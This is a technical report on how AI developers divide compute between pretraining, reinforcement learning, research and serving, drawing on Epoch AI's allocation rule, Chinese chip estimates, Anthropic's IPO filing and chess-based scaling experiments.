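# Spending new AI chips on serving and reinforcement learning instead of larger pretraining runs

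## Where an AI developer's computing power goes

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China, need specialised chips both to create a model and to run it for customers. Few of them have as many as they could use. Occasionally a developer or country receives a chip infusion, a large one-time addition to its stock of AI chips, for instance when a government relaxes an export rule. Developers must then choose whether to use the new chips to train a larger model, train an existing model further, let a model reason longer over each problem, or answer more users. The choice depends on what marginal compute, the next unit of computing power a developer obtains, is worth in each use. That depends partly on what the chips do in each case, and on whether the computation is done once or repeated every time somebody uses the model.

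### Five uses for the same chips

A language model consists mostly of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights through pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The training program works backwards through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the errors, then shifts the weights slightly. Nearly all of this is multiplication of large matrices. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The developer pretrains each model once, however many people use it later, but a model with more weights also needs more arithmetic for every token it generates.

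After pretraining comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights towards what scored well. Like pretraining, RL uses computing power once per model. But developers use it largely to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this takes computing power each time somebody asks a question. How much an extra unit of RL improves a model's abilities is disputed.

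Experiments can cost far more than the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, tests of ideas, synthetic data (training text that a model writes), basic research, and models that were never released. The developer pays for each experiment once, and many fail, but what it learns carries over to later models. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they leave chips waiting more often than a well-prepared final run does.

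Research by the developer's own models is a newer use. A model that writes code can also set up a small training run, read the logs and propose the next test, and many copies can do this at once. The developer pays both for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, and for the chips that run the resulting experiments. The benefit goes to future models instead of customers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much computing power this research uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's computing power only into R&D and inference for its products, and research by models presumably falls under R&D. The two shares were roughly equal in 2025, and R&D had the larger share the year before.

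Serving is inference for users and paying customers. Every request uses computing power, and the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Serving does not improve the model, but it brings in revenue, and a developer without enough chip time for it has to turn customers away or slow down their service.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Training and inference overlap, because a large part of RL is inference. In RL, the model repeatedly generates attempts through inference, and the developer scores them and uses the scores to update the model.

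Suppose a developer has a model attempt 1,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. If a rollout averages 10,000 tokens, the model generates 160 million tokens before its weights change. The chips do the same work to generate these tokens as they do to serve customers.

The developer then scores the model's attempts. A simple program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on code, so this stage may need little AI computing. Where no such check exists, another model has to judge the attempts, which requires more inference.

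Then the training program updates the weights. In a common version of the method, it compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. This stage resembles pretraining because it runs a forward and a backward pass through the model over all 160 million tokens.

The loop then repeats, and the model must generate new rollouts because the old ones came from an earlier version of it and have lost most of their value. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where the text stays fixed.

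Rollouts often use most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. According to *SortedRL* (2026), they can take 70% of the computing resources when each is limited to 16,000 tokens, and one round of rollouts for a strong reasoning model with 32 billion weights typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes. The rollouts' share of computing varies with the size of the model, the task, the number of attempts per problem and how much computing the scoring takes.

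Some of that time is spent waiting. If the update cannot start until the last rollout ends, a few very long rollouts leave most of the chips idle. Cutting them off is a poor remedy because, as *DORA* (2026) argues, the longest rollouts contain much of the reasoning that RL is supposed to reinforce. Many systems therefore generate rollouts and train at the same time on separate chips, although the model then learns partly from rollouts by a slightly older version of itself.

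All this makes a FLOP of RL dearer than a FLOP of pretraining. Denain and Wu convert arithmetic into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice. The paper assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL, though its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10%. Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s takes about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At 10% it takes 2.8 million, about two and a half times as many.

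### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Utilisation falls so low because a chip answering a request has two different jobs, and only one of them suits it well.

In prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it loads the weights from memory and applies them to perhaps thousands of tokens at once. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer.

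Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace follows from a short formula, the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both phases:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read its own memory), and I is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. Nvidia's H100 has a P of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and a B of roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. With these round figures, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed when I is below about 670 operations per byte, and peak arithmetic speed limits it when I is higher.

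A model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. With a single user, decode therefore performs about two operations per byte read from memory. At that ratio, the chip runs at 0.3% of its peak and cannot write more than about 43 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic. Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes 4,000 operations per byte, well into the range where arithmetic speed is the limit.

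Servers partly get around this by batching, which lets one reading of the weights serve many conversations. In the example, about 330 simultaneous conversations would bring decode up to the break-even point if weights were all the chip had to read. But each conversation has its own cache, and with long texts the caches can rival or exceed the weights in size. This probably explains why the literature looks inconsistent. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* treats attention, the part of the calculation that uses the cache, as memory-bound at any batch size, while the modelling in *SPAD* (2025) has decode shifting towards the arithmetic limit in large batches. Both can be right, because batching reduces the weight reading per conversation but not the cache reading. *SPAD* also makes an exception for prefill when prompts are as short as 64 tokens, where memory bandwidth matters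 more. The formula gives the same result, since 64 tokens make only 128 operations per byte.

Reasoning models shift computing heavily towards decode. A chat answer runs to about 500 tokens, while a reasoning trace can exceed 10,000. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning workloads spend over 99% of their time on decode. In a more controlled comparison, *Cassandra* (2026) tested small models against reasoning models with the same underlying design. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the reasoning models wrote 3 to 5.2 times as much.

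Rollouts are also long chains of thought, so memory bandwidth limits how fast they can be generated too. RL therefore needs memory bandwidth for the rollouts and arithmetic speed for the updates. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) presents a system that spreads the work over different types of chip for this reason. Serving can be divided in a similar way, and prefill and decode often run on different servers already, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). A developer with several types of chip has some freedom in choosing which work to run on each.

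### Inference for customers and inference inside the developer

Toby Ord distinguishes two uses of inference in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report published by the research organisation GovAI. Inference-at-deployment is extra computing used to answer a user's request. Inference-during-training is extra computing that the developer uses on a task so that it can train a model on the results.

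Deployment first. Letting a model reason longer makes its answers better without any change to the weights. An earlier version of Ord's argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), has a rule of thumb for the gain, counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten):

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

By this rule, a model with 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one with about 10^26.8 FLOP of pretraining. Ord uses the formula cautiously. The gain varies a lot between tasks and is largest for those with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques also reach a plateau, after which more computing doesn't help.

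This improvement uses extra computing power on every request. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it, so the developer has to trade off better answers against serving more people. Ord expects this to raise the cost per customer, give better answers to those who pay more, and reduce the incentive to steal a model's weights, since the thief would still face the running costs.

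When a developer uses inference during training, the results end up in the model's weights. For example, a strong reasoning model can write many proofs or programs, and the developer can pretrain the next model on those that pass a check. Ord's more ambitious example is iterated distillation and amplification, in which the developer boosts a model with heavy inference, trains a new model to give equally good answers without it, and repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, using a search through possible moves to boost the model. It reached a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without the search it still played at 3,055, a professional standard, so much of what the search had found was now in the weights and needed no extra computation per move.

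It is unclear whether language models can improve the same way, because most work lacks the unambiguous winner that Go has. Ord noted in October 2025 that no developer had visibly made the method work with language models, and he thought the process might plateau quickly. If it does work, he expects progress to be faster and outsiders to know less about it, because the strongest models could stay inside the company for some time.

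Reinforcement learning (RL) involves both training and inference, because the model generates rollouts to learn from. The developer runs these rollouts only during training, but RL usually produces a model that reasons at length, which increases the computing power needed for each answer it later gives. Using chips for RL can therefore add to a later shortage of serving capacity.

### China's stock of chips

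Chinese developers have far less computing power to divide among these uses. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Estimates like this measure computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

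*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the country's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up four sources.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
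| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, rented or accessed remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The remote chips are the largest item and the least certain. Without them, the total drops to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's April 2026 work on smuggling implies a similar total of roughly 2 million, because its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the remote chips for large training runs, because of the delay in long-distance communication. That objection seems doubtful, since a training run needs fast links between the chips inside a data centre, and the distance to the engineers matters much less. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million.

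H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but decoding depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the unit is a poor measure of serving capacity. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the stricter export rules of 2023. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers a single H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving. The unit can also overstate capacity. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power by rated speed, but Epoch AI warns in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that rated speed may not reflect how the chips perform in practice.

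## Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute between training and serving

Researchers at Epoch AI worked out a rule for dividing a stock of chips of any size between training and serving. The rule is based on the observation that a developer can often get the same quality of answer either by training a model more and using less computing power per answer, or by training it less and using more per answer. The rule treats all training as one use, and how to divide that between pretraining and reinforcement learning is a separate problem.

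### Trading training compute for inference compute

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) how far several techniques can trade compute between training and inference. They counted a trade as possible while its marginal rate was better than six to one.

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text, the costs are roughly

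training FLOP = 6 × N × D

inference FLOP per token = 2 × N

Halving N therefore halves the cost of every token the model later writes, and the developer makes up for the lost quality with more text. Villalobos and Atkinson took the amount of extra text from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. In practice, training to a given loss takes the least compute at around 20 tokens per weight, so an overtrained model is one trained on well over that many.

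Pruning removes weights after training. In the version Epoch AI analysed, the developer trains a model, sets the 20% of weights with the smallest values to zero, returns the others to their starting values and trains again. After about ten rounds, only a tenth of the weights remain, and each use takes a tenth of the compute. Because later rounds train a smaller network, the whole process takes about 4.5 times the compute of a single training run. The data came from image models, and Epoch AI suspected that overfitting explained part of the result. It did not expect language models to behave the same way.

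Tree search can replace some training compute with compute used when the program runs. Villalobos and Atkinson studied this in programs that play the board game Hex using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search. A weak program could make up for 1 OOM less training with about 1.6 OOMs more search. Close to perfect play, this ratio almost reversed, and at perfect play the tradeoff disappeared.

With repeated sampling, the model attempts the same task k times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

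chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This helps the user only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A test suite can do that for a program, but for other tasks the selection method may discard the correct answer, and more attempts eventually stop helping.

| Technique | Change in training compute (OOMs) | Change in inference compute (OOMs) |
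|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 more | 0.7 less |
| Pruning | about 1 more | about 1 less |
| Tree search (Hex) | up to 1.6 either way | up to 1.6 the other way |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 less | 1.45 more |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 less | 6 more |

The last row has the weakest support. Epoch AI extended a curve fitted to AlphaCode, a programming model, over twice the range of the data. The benefit of more attempts levelled off on mathematics problems, and Epoch AI had low confidence that programming would be different.

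As a rule of thumb, each technique saves about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of compute in either training or serving and adds somewhat more than 1 OOM to the other. Some techniques can be combined to save more. Overtraining combines well with tree search, but probably not with pruning, since overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of weights. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a combination could save at most 2 to 3 OOMs for ordinary tasks.

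### The derivation

Ege Erdil turned these measurements into a rule in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. He started from the observation that a year of inference at OpenAI took about as much compute as training a model, with no obvious reason for the two to match. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took on the order of 10 trillion tokens, each needing about three times as much compute as an inference token because training also runs a backward pass.

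Erdil explains that a lopsided division wastes compute. Suppose a developer spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference, and can cut inference compute to a tenth, with no loss of quality, by using ten times as much compute for training. Doing so reduces the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

For the general case, let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that β OOMs of training replace α OOMs of inference. Then for any number t, the pair

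(T × 10^(−βt), I × 10^(αt))

gives users the same quality as the original T and I. The total cost of the pair is

C(t) = T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

If T and I were already the cheapest combination, C(t) has its minimum at t = 0, so its slope there is zero. Differentiating and dividing by the common factor log 10 gives

α × I − β × T = 0

and therefore

training's share = T/(T + I) = α/(α + β)

Quality stays the same if training compute T rises by a small amount, β%, and inference compute I falls by α%. This change adds β% of T to total compute and removes α% of I, so repeating it lowers the total until those two amounts are equal.

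Erdil checks the rule with a total of 300 zettaFLOP, α = 2 and β = 1, so that ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same quality by a factor of 100. An equal split of 150 each is wasteful, because the developer could use 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) more training compute and 0.2 OOM less inference compute and get the same quality with 188.8 + 94.6 = 283.4 zettaFLOP. The rule gives 200 for training and 100 for inference. From that split, the same step raises the total to 251.8 + 63.1 = 314.9, and the reverse step raises it to 317.4.

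The example also shows that a moderate mistake wastes little compute. The minimum for that quality is practically 283.4, so the equal split wasted less than 6% of the compute, even though the true exchange rate was two to one. According to Erdil, one side should get more than ten times as much compute as the other only if α is above 10 or below 0.1 (with β = 1), and the measured trade-offs are far from those values. Ord's rule of thumb, that one OOM of inference is worth 0.7 OOM of pretraining, gives training a 59% share.

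Erdil left "somewhat more than" out of the rule of thumb for simplicity. Including it turns the single best split into a range. If cutting compute by one order of magnitude on either side requires 1.5 orders of magnitude more on the other, no shift between them reduces total compute while training's share is between 40% and 60%.

### Dividing a chip infusion

The same reasoning applies when a developer receives new chips and wants to answer as many queries as possible at a fixed quality. Take α = β = 1. Doubling training compute then halves the inference that each query needs, so

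queries served ∝ T × I

Suppose the developer has 100 units of compute in training and 100 in serving, for a product of 10,000, and new chips add 200 units. Splitting the new units equally gives 200 × 200 = 40,000, four times as many queries. Putting them all on one side gives 300 × 100 = 30,000, three times as many. A developer that starts with 150 units in training and 50 in serving has a product of 7,500 and faces quite different options.

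| Use of 200 new units | Starting from 100 training, 100 serving | Starting from 150 training, 50 serving |
|---|---|---|
| All to training | 3 times the queries | 2.3 times |
| All to serving | 3 times | 5 times |
| Best split | 4 times (100 to each) | 5.3 times (50 to training, 150 to serving) |

The difference arises because one more unit of training adds I to the product, while one more unit of serving adds T. For the unbalanced developer, with 150 units in training and 50 in serving, a new unit is worth three times as much in serving, so the first 100 should all go there. The two sides are then level, and the remaining 100 can be divided equally. Sending all 200 to serving would give the developer about 6% fewer queries than this split, while sending them all to training would give it less than half as many. Service shortages at several Chinese developers in 2026 suggest that some of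 them are closer to the unbalanced case than to the balanced one.

### Increasing returns from serving one model many times

In the balanced case, the developer doubled its compute from 200 units to 400 and served four times as many queries. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* explains why. Extra chips can run more copies of a model, and they can also train it further, which makes every copy more efficient. Companies can't do this with human workers, because each person has to learn separately.

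The argument needs two assumptions about output, written as f(T, I). With training fixed, twice the inference compute gives twice the output. And for any x, the developer can cut training by a factor of x and keep the same output by raising inference by a factor of x^c, where c is the α/β of Erdil's rule. Setting x equal to T then gives

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), which is proportional to I × T^c

Doubling both T and I multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is 4 if c = 1 and about 2.8 if c = 0.5. The same formula gives Erdil's rule again, since I × T^c is largest for a fixed T + I when training's share is c/(1 + c).

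The number of queries served therefore also depends on how the chips are divided among developers. Under these assumptions, one developer with 400 units serves 40,000 queries, while two developers with 200 units each serve 10,000 apiece, or 20,000 in total, because each has to train its own model.

Epoch AI shows that the same exponent follows even if training and inference compute can be traded only while their ratio stays between two fixed limits. Returns cannot increase forever, though. If they did, with enough chips, generating a token would eventually take less than one FLOP, which is impossible. In practice, extra training stops helping with any given task at some point, so a developer can expect increasing returns only for some number of doublings.

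The authors also apply the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make the chips they run on. Each doubling of the chip stock doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c, so growth accelerates without limit. This version assumes that chips never wear out and that all output is reinvested. Like the basic argument, it ignores prices.

### How smooth the exchange is

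Erdil's rule treats α and β as constants, and he says in a footnote that only the exchange rate near the developer's current position matters. But that rate changes quickly, at least for overtraining. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that each training budget has one best balance of weights and text, and that a smaller model trained on more text takes less work to serve but moves away from that balance. Small moves take almost no extra training compute. If both exponents in the Chinchilla law are 0.3, which is close to the published estimates, cutting the weights by 10% takes only about 0.3% more training compute to reach the same loss, and halving them takes 20% more. With deeper cuts, the extra compute rises steeply, until no amount of text can make up for the missing weights. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) calculate an elasticity of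 substitution between weights and text of about 0.76, where anything below 1 means that the two work best when they grow together.

A developer that serves many users should always overtrain a little, and it can use the rule to decide when to stop. It can't use the rule to calculate the final compute shares in advance, because α and β depend on the stopping point.

Some tasks allow little exchange between training and serving compute. Villalobos and Atkinson leave tasks that need specific facts out of their general estimate. A model that never learned a date won't find it in a hundred tries unless it happens to guess it and something can check the guess.

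The closest 2026 work to a joint fit of both sides comes from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They added a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla law,

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^γ

where k is the number of attempts, and G and γ are two more fitted constants. A fixed inference budget buys more attempts from a smaller model, because k equals the budget divided by 2N. The researchers fitted this formula, and a second one that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million weights. Both pointed to much smaller models, trained on much more text, than the Chinchilla law recommends.

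Roberts and colleagues then compared real models with the same training budget and the same inference budget. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million weights, trained on some 3,000 tokens per weight, found a correct answer 57.9% of the time with about 27 attempts per question. The 901-million-weight model that was best under the Chinchilla approach had roughly one attempt per question and found a correct answer 18.4% of the time. The small, overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. They still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tried it, though the best amount of overtraining fell somewhat.

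This supports the idea that developers should plan training with inference in mind. It does not test Erdil's rule, because the researchers set the training and inference budgets separately instead of dividing one total between them. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect check that uses no compute. The models were tiny, so the forecasts for large training runs extrapolate far beyond the data.

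Two theoretical papers weigh training against inference directly, using simplified, exactly solvable models. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), the best division of a single budget is the one where the last unit of compute would help equally in training or in extra attempts at a problem. Up to a point, more training also makes each extra attempt more useful, so the best division shifts towards training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra attempts beat extra training when the task is easy enough and there is a good method for choosing among the answers, but that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. A developer whose customers bring hard problems whose answers can't be reliably checked should therefore spend a larger share on training than Erdil's equal split.

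### Demand, types of chip and the length of a training run

Queries served are worth something only if customers want them. Hao and Merrill model a company whose price per token falls as it sells more:

price = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here t is the number of tokens sold, f(q) rises with the quality of the model, and ω and δ are constants. The most profitable output is

t* = (ω × f(q) − cost of computing one token) ÷ 2δ

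As computing gets cheaper, t* approaches a ceiling at half the quantity that would drive the price to zero. Beyond that, more serving chips earn nothing, and only a better AI model raises the ceiling. A developer whose customers already have all they want should put its new chips into training until the added revenue from better quality no longer covers the cost. Developers may be close to that point. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, Epoch's economic model implies that training compute can grow profitably by up to about 4.1 times a year, while the actual rate is 5 times. But Epoch's model assumes a monopoly, and competing companies have less reason to limit output to protect the price.

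The rule also treats every unit of compute as equally good for training and serving. Real chips differ, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast they can generate answers. Erdil mentions this but doesn't account for it. Using two types of chip can reduce the problem. Suppose the balanced developer's 200 new units come as chips that train at full speed but serve at half speed. If it splits the new chips equally, it ends up with 200 units of training and 150 of serving, and serves three times as many queries as before. If it trains on the new chips and moves all its old ones to serving, it has 200 units of each and serves four times as many queries as before, the same as if the new chips served at full speed.

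Training also takes time, while new chips can start serving at once. Suppose a run lasts six months. The balanced developer that splits its infusion serves twice as many queries as before during the run, using the old model, and four times as many afterwards. If it had put the whole infusion into serving, it would have served three times as many from the first day. The split takes twelve months to catch up in total queries served. The developer that started at 150 and 50 would need two years, and by then it will probably have replaced the model, so it can send the whole infusion to serving.

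Growth in compute favors training. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with OpenAI, whose spending triples each year. At Anthropic's rate, a developer's compute roughly doubles every six months if prices hold steady. For example, a developer might have 100, 200 and 400 units in three successive half-years, always split them equally between training and serving, and serve each model in the half-year after its training. In the middle period, an extra unit of serving runs a model trained with 50 units, while an extra unit of training improves a model that will be served with 200. The extra training unit therefore yields four times as many additional queries, if the developer can wait for them. Each model still uses twice as much compute in serving as in training, which fits Erdil's remark that inference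 may take more in total because later compute is cheaper.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 gives a rare look at how an AI company divides its compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude accounted for up to $640 million more, which brings serving to about a third of the total. The rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

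Anthropic's split between training and serving is unequal but within the range that Erdil's rule allows. A serving share of one third corresponds to α = 2 and β = 1. How well the rule fits depends on what counts as training. If final training runs took only a tenth of the research total, as in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent about $0.6 billion on them and five times as much on serving. But experiments probably count as training too, because they are one-time costs.

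The filing is also relevant to the rule's assumptions. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over four families of chips, so it treats them as at least partly interchangeable. It says that customer demand exceeds its available compute, which makes unlimited demand a fair approximation for now. Erdil's assumption that developers know future demand is less realistic. Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years in advance, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). When demand exceeds what it has booked, it buys short-term compute, usually at a higher price, Tom's Hardware reports.

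Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. But serving's share fell while demand exceeded what the company could supply, so it presumably valued the next model more than the extra revenue it could have earned immediately. This is consistent with the growth example for a developer whose stock of compute is growing fourfold each year.

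## Experiments that divide training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer that follows Erdil's rule still has to decide how to split the training share between pretraining and RL. Researchers had mostly studied these stages separately, because a sweep over both takes too much compute at the size of a commercial model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed by training small models to play chess.

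### Chess as a small copy of the training pipeline

Shen and colleagues wrote each chess move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and any special event such as check. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The games came from a collection of 54 billion tokens, and the pretraining budgets ranged from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

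The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, a short stage in which a model imitates worked examples. The researchers had to make these examples themselves, so they had a pretrained model with 200 million weights play out several continuations from each puzzle position. They merged the continuations into a tree, wrote it out branch by branch, and added the best continuation as the answer. The models therefore learned to write chains of thought made up entirely of chess moves.

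The researchers then used RL to train the models on about 62,000 chess puzzles. Each puzzle has only one correct line of play, so a program can check an answer perfectly. The model tried each puzzle eight times, and an attempt scored 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The final test used 1,480 other puzzles in five levels of difficulty. The main results leave out the hardest level, which the models rarely solved.

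One set of experiments applied RL to models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights), starting from versions with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. The compute comparison counted 6 operations per weight for each pretraining token and 10 for each rollout token: 2 to generate the token, 2 to run a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far, and 6 to update the weights.

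### The best share for RL

For each model size and total budget, Shen and colleagues looked for the split that solved the most puzzles on a single attempt. With small budgets, the best split gave nearly all the compute to pretraining. Starting RL earlier left more compute for it, but this did not make up for starting from a weaker model. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-weight model.

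The researchers then fitted one formula to all 36 runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate on a single attempt, C is RL compute, and C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, N is its number of weights, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the success rate at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

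Pretraining affects both f and g. A lower pretraining loss raises f. Ranking the models by this loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by their success rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. More pretraining text raises g, so the model learns faster from RL. When the researchers refitted the formula with one model size left out each time, ten times as much text added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size had a weaker effect in the same direction.

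The best split follows in the same way as Erdil's. Suppose ten times as much RL compute would raise the success rate by g, and ten times as much pretraining compute would raise it by h. At the best split, the last unit of compute is worth the same in both stages, which gives

RL's share = g/(g + h)

If the best share for RL is 5%, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute helps 19 times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. At 32%, it helps only about twice as much. The best share for RL rises with the budget because h shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, while g grows with the amount of text.

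Shen and colleagues also used the formula to score combinations of model size and compute split that they had not trained. For each budget they searched 13 model sizes and hundreds of splits, so model size could grow with the budget too. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-weight model was best and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-weight model was best. By their fitted pretraining law, the larger model needs about 70 times as much pretraining compute, so RL's share rises only about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in total compute. The best balance between model size and amount of pretraining text hardly changed when RL followed pretraining.

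When the researchers predicted each run's result from the other 35 runs, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to 4.8 points when they predicted the largest model's runs using only the smaller models, so predictions for still larger models are at least that uncertain. They also report that they did not set up the position encoding in fine-tuning as intended, which hurt the small models most and may have distorted the comparison between sizes. Many splits did nearly as well as the best one, though, so these errors matter less for choosing a split.

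The shares are in FLOP, which cost more in RL than in pretraining. But g and h describe tenfold increases, which are the same in FLOP, chip-hours or dollars, so a developer can read 28% roughly as RL's share of its chip-hours. With the 25% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL used earlier, that would be only about 13% of the FLOP.

RL's rising share may also depend on how much compute goes to supervised fine-tuning, the stage between pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, so any compute left after pretraining had to go to RL. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) instead uses a solvable model to divide a budget among all three stages. Pretraining again gets the largest share, but RL's share first rises with the total budget and then falls. For a given amount of pretraining, a larger budget for the two later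 stages moves the best split between them towards fine-tuning. The model is very simple, but its result is a reason not to assume that the chess trend continues indefinitely.

In their one check outside chess, the chess researchers pretrained a language model with about a billion weights on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions, trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then put each version through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. As in chess, versions with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This supports the form of the law but doesn't confirm the shares, because the researchers tested only one model size and did not search for the best split.

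### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

In the chess law, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the success rate. This can't continue forever, because a success rate can't pass 100%. The straight line is an approximation to a short stretch of a longer S-shaped curve, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had fitted to models whose pretraining was already complete. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that learned to solve mathematics problems. Their law is

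R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and R(C) is the rate after C GPU-hours of RL. A is the ceiling, the success rate that the model approaches with unlimited RL compute. C_mid, the midpoint, is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

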